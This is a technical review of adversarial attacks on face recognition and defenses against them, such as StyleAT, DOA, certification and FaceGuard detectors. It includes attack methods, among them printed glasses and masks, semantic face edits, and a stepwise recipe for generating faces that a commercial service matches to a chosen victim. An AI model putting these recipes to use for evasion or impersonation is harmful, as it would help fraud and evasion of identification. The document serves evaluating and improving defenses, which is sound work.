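The physical impersonation figure is unreliable. It averages three attackers: one who succeeded in all ten photographs, one who succeeded in only one, and one who never succeeded. Each attacker had a different, randomly chosen target, and the attacks on the undefended network used other targets. The choice of target matters a lot, since one attacker also failed in all ten photographs against an undefended network with 100 people on file. The simulated attacks used far more photographs and are better evidence that DOA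 makes impersonation harder.

The dodging result is easier to trust, because all three attackers succeeded in at least nine of ten photographs and the simulation supports it. An attacker doesn't even need to know about the defense, since glasses designed for the undefended LightCNN-DVG dodged the defended version 63% of the time. DOA may be worth having for an employer who uses face recognition to keep strangers out and worries mainly about impersonation, but it is of little use to police looking for a wanted person in a crowd, because it fails against dodging.

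*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) presents an improved attack that builds a patch from soft gray blobs, adding one at a time, using only the similarity scores from an ArcFace model. When the patch was printed and worn, most video frames matched unrelated people better than they matched the wearer. These trials used a standard ArcFace model, so they don't show whether occlusion training would have stopped the patch.

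The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes another attack, which combines a patch with faint noise over the whole face and succeeds more often than a patch alone. DOA trains on the patch but not the noise. The survey also notes that flat accessories work less well against commercial systems and that anti-spoofing checks can detect them, so a deployed product may stop some glasses that fool its recognition network.

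## Training against edits of age, pose and expression

Glasses and patches change a small part of a picture, but an attacker can also change the whole face in ways that look natural, such as adding a few years, turning the head slightly or hinting at a smile. Researchers call these changes semantic edits because they alter what the picture shows. The attack program searches for the mix of edits most likely to cause a recognition error. *SemanticAdv* (2019), an early attack of this kind, edited single attributes of a face and fooled a real face verification platform in 67.7% of attempts, without sending it any queries first. In the paper's experiments, neither existing pixel-based defenses nor attribute-based ones stopped the attack.

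A pixel budget, which limits how much each pixel may change, can't describe edits of age, pose or expression. Suppose Anna turns her head slightly and the edge of her cheek moves by two pixels. Some pixels along that edge now show dark background instead of skin and may change by 150 levels. A budget of eight levels would rule out the turn, while a budget of 150 would let the attacker paint in much of another person's face.

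### A budget on the generator's code

Attackers instead limit the change to an image generator's internal code. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, used StyleGAN, a GAN whose code has 512 numbers. They allowed changes in only five directions, which control pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. Each direction i has its own limit εᵢ, and the changes δᵢ share one budget:

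Σᵢ (δᵢ/εᵢ)² ≤ 1

The limit is 0.5 for pose and 0.8 for a smile. An attacker who uses half of the pose limit uses a quarter of the shared budget, and so can still change the smile by up to 0.8 × √0.75 = 0.69. With 100,000 people on file, the attack reduced the accuracy of three well-known recognizers to between 71.0% and 84.9%. It used the largest share of its budget on eyeglasses.

BoundStyle, the attack that Shapira and colleagues built for their defense StyleAT, drops the five directions and limits only the total length of the change. It starts by finding a code l from which the generator redraws the attacker's photograph almost exactly. This includes adjusting the generator's own weights slightly to fit the photograph. With G for the generator, E for the embedding and xₑ for the photograph on file, the attack then solves:

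minimize over δ: cos( E(G(l + δ)), E(xₑ) ), subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ β

The search works like PGD with a random start and 30 steps, except that it shortens δ to length β whenever δ is longer than β.

Shapira and colleagues examined the main directions of the resulting edits at their largest budget, β = 3. These made people look older or younger, turned the head, changed the lighting and the shape of the nose, and slightly altered the width of the face. The changes to nose shape and face width are a concern because these features help to tell people apart.

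Shapira and colleagues' second attack adapts *DiffPrivate* (Le and Carlsson, 2025), which uses Stable Diffusion, a generator that produces images by removing noise step by step. The attack changes the generator's code for a photograph until the embedding has moved far enough, and a mask confines the changes to important regions of the face. Shapira and colleagues added a limit on the length of the change, which they set at values from 1 to 6. This limit and BoundStyle's β apply to different codes, so their values aren't comparable.

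### When an edited face stops being the same person

A photograph of Anna at 60 shows Anna, even if people who knew her at 30 would not recognize her. When a generator ages a photograph of her by 30 years, the result is only a guess at how she might look, and people can disagree about whether it resembles her closely enough to count as a picture of her.

Pérez and colleagues set their limits on the edits by looking at generated faces and judging which ones arguably still showed the same person. They warn that larger edits could change the person's identity. Their test faces also came from the generator, so there was no real person to compare them with.

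Shapira and colleagues put the question to 181 volunteers. Each judged 30 pairs of images, 20 of the same person and 10 of different people. Each same-person pair had one unedited image and one that was either unedited or attacked. The table compares the volunteers' accuracy on attacked pairs with that of an undefended ResNet, in percent. The ResNet figures combine the two test sets, LFW and VGG-Face, weighted by number of pairs.

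| Attack and budget | People | Undefended ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle, 1 | 64.8 | 89.5 |
| BoundStyle, 1.5 | 57.3 | 79.0 |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 48.2 | 66.1 |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 54.9 | 54.4 |
| DiffPrivate, 5 | 54.5 | 33.7 |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 47.0 | 26.9 |

Many of BoundStyle's images don't qualify as adversarial examples, because people failed on them more often than the network did. DiffPrivate's strongest images fit the definition better, since people scored about 20 points higher than the network on them.

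The comparison is rough because the volunteers were judging strangers and may have answered "different" whenever they were unsure. They reached only about 85% accuracy on unedited pairs, compared with more than 99% for the network. But even relative to their own score on unedited pairs, people lost more accuracy than the network at BoundStyle budgets of 1 to 2. At a budget of 3, two thirds of their answers were "different", so it isn't clear that a recognizer should accept those pairs. The results at budgets of 1 to 2 are more meaningful, although those edits also remove much of what identifies the person.

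### Making the attack fast enough for training

Adversarial training requires new attacks for every batch, so a slow attack is of little use. BoundStyle took 8.3 seconds per image and DiffPrivate took 79 on the same graphics processor (GPU). StyleAT makes eight training passes through 52,269 pairs of photographs. At these speeds, editing one photograph per pair on every pass would take a single GPU about 40 days with BoundStyle and 383 days with DiffPrivate.

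DiffPrivate does little damage when it is cut short. When Shapira and colleagues gave it six seconds per image and no limit on the size of the edit, the undefended ResNet still recognized 98.6% of the LFW pairs. BoundStyle does much of its damage early. At its largest budget, it reduced the same network's accuracy from 99.1% to 51.2% in three steps and to 39.5% in 30. StyleAT therefore trains with three steps, which cause about four fifths of the accuracy loss that 30 steps do.

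The method fine-tunes an already trained network. Each batch goes through three branches:

1. **Clean:** the network compares unaltered photographs, which is meant to preserve ordinary accuracy.
2. **Edited:** BoundStyle edits one photograph of each pair with a budget of 3, pushing its embedding away from that of the unedited version.
3. **Edited plus pixel noise:** two PGD steps add noise of up to 24 color levels to the edited photograph, pushing it away from the person's other photograph.

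Each branch has its own triplet loss, which uses the most similar face of a different person in the batch as the negative. For ResNet, the three losses have weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2. For RepVGG, the other network in the study, the weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so most of the training signal comes from edited faces.

The training pairs come from MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity photographs. Training one network took about four days on eight GPUs, or 32 GPU-days, and Shapira and colleagues needed several runs to choose the settings. Finding the codes and fitting the generator took another nine GPU-days, but they had to do this only once. A batch holds 32 pairs, so the "most similar stranger" is the closest of a few dozen people and may not look very similar.

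### Results when the attacker knows the defense

The table gives white-box accuracy on same-person pairs, in percent. The test used 216 pairs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face. DOA, the rectangle training designed for glasses and patches, is included for comparison. None of these networks was trained using DiffPrivate.

| Test set, network | Defense | Clean | BoundStyle 1 | BoundStyle 2 | BoundStyle 3 | DiffPrivate 4 | DiffPrivate 5 | DiffPrivate 6 |
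|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, ResNet | none | 99.1 | 93.5 | 70.8 | 39.5 | 71.8 | 41.7 | 33.8 |
| LFW, ResNet | DOA | 99.1 | 94.9 | 69.4 | 35.4 | 85.6 | 54.6 | 42.6 |
| LFW, ResNet | StyleAT | 99.5 | 97.7 | 84.3 | 50.7 | 86.6 | 54.2 | 47.2 |
| LFW, RepVGG | none | 99.1 | 92.6 | 69.4 | 40.5 | 72.7 | 43.5 | 38.0 |
| LFW, RepVGG | DOA | 99.5 | 93.1 | 72.7 | 34.5 | 89.4 | 59.7 | 43.1 |
| LFW, RepVGG | StyleAT | 99.5 | 97.2 | 84.7 | 54.3 | 92.6 | 64.4 | 50.0 |
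| VGG-Face, ResNet | none | 100.0 | 84.0 | 59.6 | 34.6 | 30.3 | 22.6 | 17.4 |
| VGG-Face, ResNet | DOA | 99.4 | 82.7 | 55.8 | 28.9 | 38.1 | 27.1 | 16.1 |
| VGG-Face, ResNet | StyleAT | 100.0 | 88.5 | 65.4 | 35.3 | 41.9 | 27.7 | 18.1 |
| VGG-Face, RepVGG | none | 100.0 | 80.8 | 60.3 | 32.0 | 32.3 | 22.6 | 17.4 |
| VGG-Face, RepVGG | DOA | 98.7 | 79.5 | 57.0 | 27.6 | 40.0 | 26.5 | 21.3 |
| VGG-Face, RepVGG | StyleAT | 99.4 | 89.1 | 69.9 | 35.7 | 43.2 | 31.0 | 20.6 |

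On LFW, StyleAT roughly halved the number of failures at BoundStyle budgets of 1 and 2. For ResNet, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 84.3% at a budget of 2, and from 39.5% to 50.7% at a budget of 3. These gains hold up against a 30-step attack, although training used only three steps, so the network learned to resist more than the weak attack it was trained on. However, Shapira and colleagues chose 30 steps by testing an undefended ResNet, and an attack on a defended network may need more.

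The benefit was much smaller on VGG-Face than on LFW, so the LFW results alone would give too favorable a picture. At a budget of 3, ResNet improved from 34.6% to 35.3%, a difference of one pair. At a budget of 2, ResNet gained about six points and RepVGG about ten. The 95% confidence intervals of the defended and undefended networks overlap at every budget, but the evidence is stronger than this overlap suggests, because both networks were tested on the same pairs and StyleAT did better at every budget.

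DOA helped against DiffPrivate about as much as StyleAT did on ResNet, but it mostly made the networks slightly less robust to BoundStyle. Training on patches evidently doesn't make a network more robust to edits that age or widen a face.

### How much of the gain comes from pixel noise

DiffPrivate's edits seem to carry faint pixel noise along with the visible changes. They contain more fine detail than BoundStyle's edits, and filters that remove fine detail weaken the attack considerably. Shapira and colleagues therefore added the noise branch, and they also trained a ResNet without it. The table shows accuracy on LFW under white-box DiffPrivate attacks.

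| DiffPrivate budget | No defense | StyleAT without the noise branch | Full StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.8 | 79.6 | 86.6 |
| 5 | 41.7 | 46.3 | 54.2 |
| 6 | 33.8 | 38.0 | 47.2 |

Much of the network's protection against DiffPrivate, an attack new to it, came from training on pixel noise. The noise branch supplied about half of the gain at a budget of 4 and more than two thirds at a budget of 6. The edited faces alone brought a gain of four to eight points. Against BoundStyle, the noise branch changed accuracy by only about one point in either direction.

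### When the attacker doesn't know about the defense

StyleAT looks far stronger against a gray-box attacker, who prepares the images on the undefended network. On LFW, the defended RepVGG recognized 88.9% of pairs under the strongest DiffPrivate attack. Its accuracy was 50.0% when the attacker knew the defense, and the undefended network's was 38.0%. The gain over no defense is therefore 50.9 points in one case and 12.0 in the other. (The paper's introduction puts the largest gain against DiffPrivate at 46.3 points, which doesn't match its own results.)

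Much of the larger gain may have little to do with learning to handle edits. Images that DiffPrivate builds against one network often fail against any other. On LFW, they fooled other undefended networks only about 43% as often as the network they were built for. A rough estimate for simply swapping RepVGG for a different undefended network is then:

success against RepVGG itself: 100 − 38.0 = 62.0%

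expected success against another network: 0.43 × 62.0 = 26.7%

expected accuracy: 100 − 26.7 = 73.3%

By this estimate, about 35 of the 50.9 points could come just from the attacker having the wrong network. The true share is probably smaller, because a fine-tuned network resembles its original more than a separately trained one does.

The gray-box results against BoundStyle are more convincing. BoundStyle's images transfer better, keeping about 76% of their original success rate on LFW. By the same calculation, a change of network would therefore produce a gain of only about 15 points for ResNet at a budget of 3, while StyleAT gained up to 33.3 points.

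Ordinary filters such as blurring and JPEG compression raised accuracy by at most 6.0 points against BoundStyle and by up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, raised accuracy by up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6.0 points against BoundStyle. The attackers did not know about the filters, so these figures are optimistic.

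Le and Carlsson found that DiffPrivate's changes were harder to filter out. On a set of celebrity portraits, DiffPrivate still protected 92% to 98% of the photographs after ordinary filtering, but only 35% after DiffPure. Le and Carlsson set no fixed limit on the change to the code, which may be why filtering was less effective on their images.

### Ordinary accuracy and false matches

Shapira and colleagues say that StyleAT maintains or slightly improves clean accuracy. On LFW, both networks went from 99.1% to 99.5%, or from 214 to 215 correct pairs out of 216. On VGG-Face, RepVGG got one fewer pair right. The test is large enough to rule out losses as big as those in RobFR, but it could easily miss a loss of one point. It also used a lenient threshold, with a false accept rate of 1%, and any loss would probably be larger at a stricter one.

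Training on strong edits could also make the network too tolerant of changes that matter. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that image classifiers trained to ignore small changes were more likely than undefended ones to keep the same prediction when a change altered what the image showed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) attributes this problem to perturbation budgets that allow changes to the true label.

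StyleAT's training budget appears large enough for edits to make a face look like a different person. It trains with β = 3, and since each step is at least as long as the whole budget, most training edits probably end at or near the limit. Volunteers thought two thirds of the full 30-step edits of that size showed someone else. If a training edit makes Anna look like she could be her own cousin, the network still has to match the picture to Anna, and it may later accept the real cousin as well. The threshold keeps false accepts at 1% for ordinary pairs of strangers, but the rate could be higher for relatives and lookalikes.

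The experiments don't settle this, because they cover only dodging. Shapira and colleagues chose dodging because it is harder to defend against than impersonation, and the results for printed glasses support that choice. But a network that tolerates larger changes to a face might also be easier to fool by impersonation. *Adv-Attribute* (2022) impersonates a chosen person by editing attributes with StyleGAN, and *Adv-TGD* (2026) uses a diffusion model guided by text descriptions. Running both attacks against a network before and after StyleAT, at the same false accept rate, would show whether the training makes impersonation easier. *DiffAttack* (2026), another diffusion-based attack, would add a second dodging test with a method absent from training.

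## Whether training on known attacks protects against new ones

A developer can train only on attacks that someone has already invented. Kilany and Mahfouz describe the usual result: adversarially trained systems withstand specific attacks but remain vulnerable to attacks that work by other means. The argument for expecting broader protection has three premises:

1. Training makes the network's decisions stable under every change in some set, such as all noise of up to eight color levels.
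2. The new attack makes a change that lies inside this set or close to it.
3. Stability extends a little way beyond the set, because a network doesn't suddenly become erratic at the edge of its training budget.

A new attack algorithm that stays within the perturbation limit used in training makes changes from the set the model was trained to resist, so protection against it requires only that the model's output stay stable across that set. A new kind of change, such as a patterned face mask, may lie far outside the set.

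### New algorithms within the same budget

If a network were stable under every change within the budget, the attacker's search method wouldn't matter. Training can't guarantee this stability, because it covers only the changes that its own search finds. The network may therefore be less accurate against other searches than against the one used in training. This gap can be enormous when training uses a one-step search, but it is usually small when training uses many steps. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with seven attack steps lost only about four points of accuracy when the attacker took 20.

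NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) lists adversarial training as one of three kinds of defense that have proved resilient, after researchers had broken many others. In one study it cites, researchers got past 13 published defenses by designing an adaptive attack for each. The taxonomy also states that a stronger training attack produces a more resilient model. It notes that adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy and that generating attacks throughout training takes a lot of computation, and it calls the design of models that are both robust and accurate an open problem. Training on stronger attacks covers a given set of changes more thoroughly, but that gives no reason to expect protection against changes outside the set.

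In open-set systems, stability on the training faces also has to carry over to people the network has never seen. When Arvinte and colleagues trained on pairs of real photographs with adversarial rectangles, the loss on new people rose while the training loss kept falling. The defense can therefore fail on new people even when the attack is a known one.

### New kinds of change

A short calculation shows how little a guarantee for one kind of change implies about another. Suppose a network is perfectly stable under any noise of up to eight levels per color value. An ℓ2 attacker may put the whole change into a single value, so the guarantee covers every ℓ2 attack only if the total change has length eight or less. Spread over the 37,632 values of a 112 × 112 color image, that is a root-mean-square change of:

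8 / √37,632 = 0.04 levels

Networks do better than this in practice. The PGD-trained models in RobFR withstood larger ℓ2 changes than undefended ones did, although the gain was smaller than under ℓ∞. So stability extends beyond the training budget, but how far has to be measured. Printed glasses change some pixels by 100 levels or more, which was too much for the noise-trained networks that Wu and colleagues tested.

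Real attackers can use changes that training did not cover, often crude ones such as masks and wigs, and training on faint pixel noise does not obviously protect against these. NIST reports that ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, in which people wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up pictures and videos of somebody else. In a later case, according to US prosecutors, a man used wigs to get fake driver's licenses verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

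### Patterned masks against networks trained on rectangles

Tong and colleagues tested directly whether protection carries over from one kind of visible object to another. They took five closed-set systems, each trained to recognize the same 100 people, and retrained them with DOA, the rectangle training that Wu and colleagues had developed. Then they simulated three dodging attacks on image files:

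- **Glasses:** the attacker colors the frames pixel by pixel.
- **Stickers:** the attacker colors rectangles on the forehead and both cheeks, which together cover about 20% of the image.
- **Masks:** the attacker colors a face mask with a grid of 16 × 8 blocks. Cloth can't reproduce fine detail, so the attacker chooses only 128 colors, and the program stretches and bends the grid to fit the face.

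Each attack ran for 200 steps and could use any color. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of the attacks against the original systems when the attacker had full knowledge, and of the masks after DOA.

| System | Glasses, no defense | Stickers, no defense | Masks, no defense | Masks after DOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 99 | 98 | 100 | over 70 |
| FaceNet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24 |
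| ArcFace18 | 100 | 100 | 100 | over 70 |
| ArcFace50 | 99 | 94 | 99 | over 70 |
| ArcFace101 | 98 | 95 | 99 | over 70 |

On VGGFace, the architecture for which Wu and colleagues had designed DOA, the defense kept the success rates of the glasses and sticker attacks below 30% but did not stop the mask attacks. On FaceNet, DOA cut the success rate of the mask attacks from 100% to 24% but helped considerably less against glasses and stickers.

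The mask's size may explain the VGGFace result. Before the program bends it, the mask covers 80 × 160 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, or about 26%. The original DOA rectangles covered about 10%, and in tests by Wu and colleagues, protection was still considerable against patches covering 20% of the image but mostly gone at 25%. The coarse pattern can't explain the masks' strength, because an attacker who could color every pixel in the same area could reproduce any such grid.

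Size can't explain the FaceNet results, though, because DOA worked best there against the largest object. The test used only one photograph per person, so the 24% could easily be 16% or 33%, but chance can't account for a drop from 100%. Whether a new attack is "close" to the training attacks apparently depends on the network as well as on the image. A developer can't judge closeness from the object's size or appearance, and a good result on one architecture is weak evidence about another.

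The masks are also a practical threat because one pattern can work for many people. When Tong and colleagues computed a single mask pattern for each group of 20 people, the pattern evaded recognition by undefended systems 56% to 91% of the time. Shared glasses patterns succeeded 2% to 62% of the time.

### Training on several attacks at once

An obvious remedy is to enlarge the training set of attacks. The developer can average the loss over the different attacks or train on whichever attack does the most damage to each photograph. The choice matters. Suppose two networks have these losses under attack:

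| Network | Noise | Glasses | Masks | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Averaging over the attacks favors network A, which an attacker can defeat by wearing a mask, while training on the worst attack favors network B. Training on the worst attack takes more computation because the program has to build every attack before it can pick the worst. Nine steps of noise, 30 steps of rectangle filling and one weight update take 40 gradient passes per batch, compared with 10 for noise alone, and the search for the rectangle's position requires further computation.

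Attackers can also combine attacks. For example, a match might clear the threshold by 10 points, while faint noise lowers its score by 8 points and glasses lower it by 6.5. Either attack alone leaves the score above the threshold, but together they lower it by 14.5 points and the match fails. A network that trains on noise and glasses in separate images is not trained on the combination.

StyleAT trained on a combination of edits and noise, which helped against DiffPrivate, an attack not used in training. DiffPrivate seems to use both, so this is evidence that training on several attacks helps against a new attack that combines elements of them. It is weaker evidence that such training helps against an attack with an element absent from training.

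### Training on perceptual distance

Instead of listing attacks, a developer could set one budget for everything that looks like a small change. A perceptual distance tries to measure this. A program feeds both images to a network trained on ordinary photographs and compares the network's internal responses. With φ for these responses, the training attack searches for the most harmful x′ that satisfies:

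‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ ε

Attackers already use perceptual measures. LowKey, a tool for protecting photographs, penalizes an altered image in proportion to its distance from the original under a perceptual measure called LPIPS, which discourages changes that people would notice.

This approach is appealing because a single budget can cover a slight shift in lighting, a small turn of the head and faint noise, even though their pixel changes have little in common. If new attackers have to stay inconspicuous, many of their images should fall within it too. But glasses and masks are plainly visible, and a budget large enough to include them would also include many changes to the face itself.

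Perceptual distance doesn't measure identity either. Two photographs of Anna in different light may be further apart than a photograph of Anna and one of her sister taken in the same room. This can be a serious problem. In the StyleAT results, volunteers took many of the edited faces for other people. A developer would therefore need to use human judgments to set the budget, and to test the trained network on kinds of change that the distance handles poorly. The distance is also computed by a network, which may have its own weaknesses that an attacker can exploit.

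### What certified bounds guarantee

Adversarial training gives evidence that attacks fail, while certification proves that they fail for a stated set of changes to a specific image. The proof covers every attack algorithm, including better ones developed later, but it does not cover changes outside the set.

For face verification, one way to get such a proof is to limit how fast the embedding can move. Suppose an ℓ2 change of length ‖δ‖ can never move the embedding E(x) by more than K · ‖δ‖. If r is the reference photograph and t the largest distance that still counts as a match, a genuine match survives every change with:

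‖δ‖ < ( t − ‖E(x) − E(r)‖ ) / K

With a cosine threshold of 0.231, t is √(2 − 2 · 0.231) = 1.24. The embeddings of a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.6 are 0.89 apart, so an attacker has to move one by at least 0.35 to break the match. If K is 0.5, this requires an image change of length at least 0.69. On a 112 × 112 color image with values scaled from 0 to 1, that is a root-mean-square change of 0.9 color levels per value. Each certificate covers only one comparison, and the guarantee is smaller for matches closer to the threshold. For a pair with a similarity of 0.3, it is 0.15 levels.

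Paik and colleagues built a certified face recognition model. According to *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, they derived a bound on how much an image can change without altering the model's decision. The guarantee covers small alterations of a given photograph, but not larger alterations or images that weren't made by altering that photograph.

Pérez and colleagues certified recognizers against edits instead of pixel noise. They used randomized smoothing, in which the program makes many random edits of the same face, runs the recognizer on all of them, and takes the most common answer. If a share p₁ of the edited faces gets the most common answer and a share p₂ gets the runner-up, no edit shorter than R can change the outcome:

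R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Here σ is the spread of the random edits, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 5%, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73. That would cover pose changes up to the limit of 0.5 set by Pérez and colleagues, but not the strongest smile they allowed, which was 0.8.

The share of faces that the recognizers both identified correctly and could certify within those limits was, in their words, "remarkably low". The method could therefore guarantee little, though attackers would not necessarily succeed on all the other faces, because failing to prove stability is different from finding a harmful edit. The guarantee also covers only five kinds of edit, made with one generator, and excludes faint noise and printed patterns.

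*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) proves a weaker result, the share of a range of edits that leaves the decision unchanged. On 100 pairs of celebrity photographs, the share was between 97.6% and 100% for the least harmful of four kinds of edit and between 60.3% and 69.7% for the most harmful. Turning the head was among the less harmful edits. These figures help estimate how a system copes with ordinary variation, but they are less useful for judging its safety against an attacker, who may need only one edit from the remaining 2.4%.

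The photographs in that test were only 64 × 64 pixels, about a third as many pixels as face recognition models often use. NIST lists poor scalability and heavy computation as limits of formal verification in general. Randomized smoothing scales better but typically certifies only some of the test images.

### Faces generated from scratch

The attack in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* makes no alteration to a photograph, so no perturbation budget applies to it. It creates a new face that looks unlike the victim, for example a woman's face for a male victim, but that the system matches to him. The attacker has a recognition model of his own and an inverse model, which draws a face from an embedding. He then proceeds as follows:

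1. Compute the embeddings of many photographs of women and find the 100 directions in which they vary most. Draw a face for each direction.
2. Ask the target system how similar the victim's photograph is to each of these 100 faces. The attacker also needs the similarities among the 100 faces themselves, but has to collect them only once.
3. Use the scores to compute the mixture of the 100 directions that comes closest to the victim's embedding.
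4. Draw the face that belongs to this mixture.

This works because embeddings have many dimensions and thresholds are low. The best mixture of k directions has an average squared cosine similarity of k/d to a random embedding with d dimensions. With 100 directions and 512 dimensions, the similarity is about √(100/512) = 0.44, well above the threshold of around 0.2 ordinary models use. The attack succeeded against Amazon's commercial face comparison service in up to 99% of cases at the default threshold and up to 41% at the strict threshold Amazon recommends for law enforcement.

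The paper also tested the attack on four adversarially trained models from RobFR and on the certified model by Paik and colleagues. The table gives success rates in percent. Each range covers five versions of the attack, one each for generating male, female, White, Black and Asian faces. The strict threshold has a false accept rate of 0.1%, and the lenient one gives the highest accuracy. "Without scores" means the attacker built the face using only his own model.

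| Model | Strict threshold | With scores, strict | Without scores, strict | Without scores, lenient | False accept rate, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, ArcFace | 0.590 | 0 | 0.5–4.0 | 9.3–39.7 | 7.2 |
| PGD training, CosFace | 0.484 | 0 | 0.2–1.2 | 6.9–22.4 | 9.7 |
| TRADES, ArcFace | 0.918 | 0 | 0.9–12.2 | 47.1–82.6 | 16.6 |
| TRADES, CosFace | 0.768 | 0 | 0.4–2.2 | 4.1–19.7 | 8.7 |
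| Paik and colleagues, certified | 0.231 | 75.7–91.2 | 11.6–39.3 | 31.7–67.3 | 3.2 |

Certification clearly failed against the new attack, while adversarial training appears at first to have stopped it completely. The failure does not contradict what Paik and colleagues proved, because a generated face is not a small alteration of an existing image. The certified model is also reasonably usable, since it accepts 84% of genuine pairs at the strict threshold.

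The zeros are much weaker evidence because, at the strict threshold, the adversarially trained models accept only 13% to 52% of genuine pairs. Their thresholds are also so high that the attack could hardly reach them. The attacker used 100 directions, but by the formula above, a threshold of 0.484 requires about 120 and one of 0.918 about 430, if the embeddings have 512 numbers and spread evenly.

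The attack also worked better without scores than with them, another sign that the zeros don't come from robustness. The paper suggests that these models' unusual similarity scores distort the attacker's calculation. In a further experiment that supports this, the researchers trained a model with a stricter loss and no adversarial examples, which raised its threshold to between 0.3 and 0.4. The generated faces then matched their targets only 2.5% to 15.5% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for two ordinary models. Unusual scores and a higher threshold can thus stop most of these attacks without adversarial training.

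Results also varied among the defended models. At the lenient threshold, the ArcFace model with TRADES was fooled 47% to 83% of the time, more often than the certified model. For the two CosFace models, several success rates were below the false accept rate, so the generated faces did no better than photographs of random strangers. That comparison is rough because the paper counts an attack as successful only if the face also shows the intended gender or race. The certified model also differs from the others in architecture and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the defense.

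Adversarial training may also not help here, because it teaches the network to keep an embedding steady when the image changes, whereas this attack exploits a network that gives similar embeddings to faces that look different. Training that makes a network too tolerant of change could make the problem worse, as Jacobsen found in image classifiers.

### Transfer attacks and face detectors in black-box tests

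Developers often test a defense against new attacks by building adversarial images on other models and checking whether they transfer. A low success rate may reflect a weak test. Tong and colleagues measured transfer to undefended closed-set systems, using attackers who knew the training data but not the architecture. Attacks on VGGFace succeeded only 8% of the time when the noise was built on a single substitute model, so a system with no defense would have looked 92% robust. Combining four substitutes and adding momentum, as in MIM, raised the success rate to 51% on VGGFace and from 42% to 92% on ArcFace18. Stickers hardly transferred with either method.

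*Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) offers an explanation for why attacks transfer poorly between models. It finds that recognition models rely on different facial features, so an attack built on one model may damage features that another barely uses. The paper's attack imitates how other models would distribute their attention over the face and tries to destroy the features they rely on. If adversarial training changes which features a model uses, an older transfer attack may fail for that reason alone, and a newer one may succeed.

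Some attacks transfer between models even when the attacker has no access to any model's internals. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* describes a gray patch that took about 10,000 similarity scores from ArcFace to make. The patch also fooled FaceNet, which had not been queried. Limiting queries to a system therefore doesn't stop an attacker who can develop the attack on a different one.

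The steps before recognition, such as face detection and resizing, can distort a black-box test as much as the choice of substitute model. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) built and tested attacks on the same ArcFace model, changing only the face detector or the resizing method. They ran three dodging attacks on 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities. The resizing method made little difference, but the detector mattered much more because each detector crops the face differently. The LowKey attack succeeded every time when it was built and tested with the same detector. When one of these steps used MediaPipe and the other used OpenCV, it succeeded 22% of the time in one arrangement and 95% in the reverse. Parlayıcı and colleagues found a similar dependence on cropping in 2026.

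An attacker can make up for part of this. Croft and colleagues computed each step of the attack over nine versions of the preprocessing, five with different crops and four with different resizing, and report that this improved transfer by up to 27%. Before crediting a defense with stopping a transfer attack, a developer should test it against an attacker who uses this method and several substitute models, then run the same altered images through the undefended network with the same detector.

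## Training detectors on known attacks

A developer can also use known attacks to train a separate network, called a detector, which labels each image as genuine or attacked before the recognizer sees it. The recognizer's weights stay the same. The system can reject a flagged image, try to repair it, or pass it to a human.

A recognizer outputs an identity, while a detector only outputs a judgment about the image. Even if both worked perfectly, each would fail in some cases that the other handles:

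| Image | Perfectly robust recognizer | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Anna logs in with a photograph that has a beauty filter on it | Accepts her | Flags the edit, so the system locks her out |
| A wanted man uploads an altered photograph of himself | Matches him to his police record | Flags the image but doesn't identify him |
| A thief holds a printed photograph of Anna up to the camera | Matches the print to Anna, so the thief gets in | Flags the print, so the thief stays out |
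| A thief adds noise to his own photograph to pass as Anna | Rejects him | Flags the image, so the thief stays out |

Shapira and colleagues use beauty filters as their example of a harmless edit, and point out that even a perfect detector doesn't identify the person in the image. They therefore see detection as an extra layer of defense. Some systems need that layer to stop attacks like the printed photograph. The photograph really does show Anna, so making the recognizer more robust can't keep the thief out.

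Rejecting flagged images works better against impersonation than against dodging. Rejection stops an impersonator from logging in, but a wanted person whose photograph the system discards still avoids identification unless someone follows up on the alarm.

### FaceGuard

Detectors tend to overfit to the attacks in their training data. In *FaceGuard*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) trained an existing detector on three gradient attacks, including FGSM and PGD. It classified 92% to 95% of images correctly when tested on those attacks, but only 68.6%, 50.0% and 50.2% when tested on three others. Half of the test images were real, so a detector that labeled every image real would also score 50%.

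FaceGuard doesn't train on a fixed collection of attacks. A generator network produces new ones throughout training, and two other networks learn from them: a detector and a purifier, which tries to remove the attack. One training step goes like this:

1. Take 16 real photographs and draw a list of 128 random numbers, z, for each.
2. The generator turns each photograph x and its z into a small change G(x, z), and the program adds this change to the photograph.
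3. The detector learns to tell the altered photographs from the real ones.
4. The purifier estimates the change and subtracts it. It learns to produce an image that looks like the original, matches it in a recognizer, and passes the detector as real.
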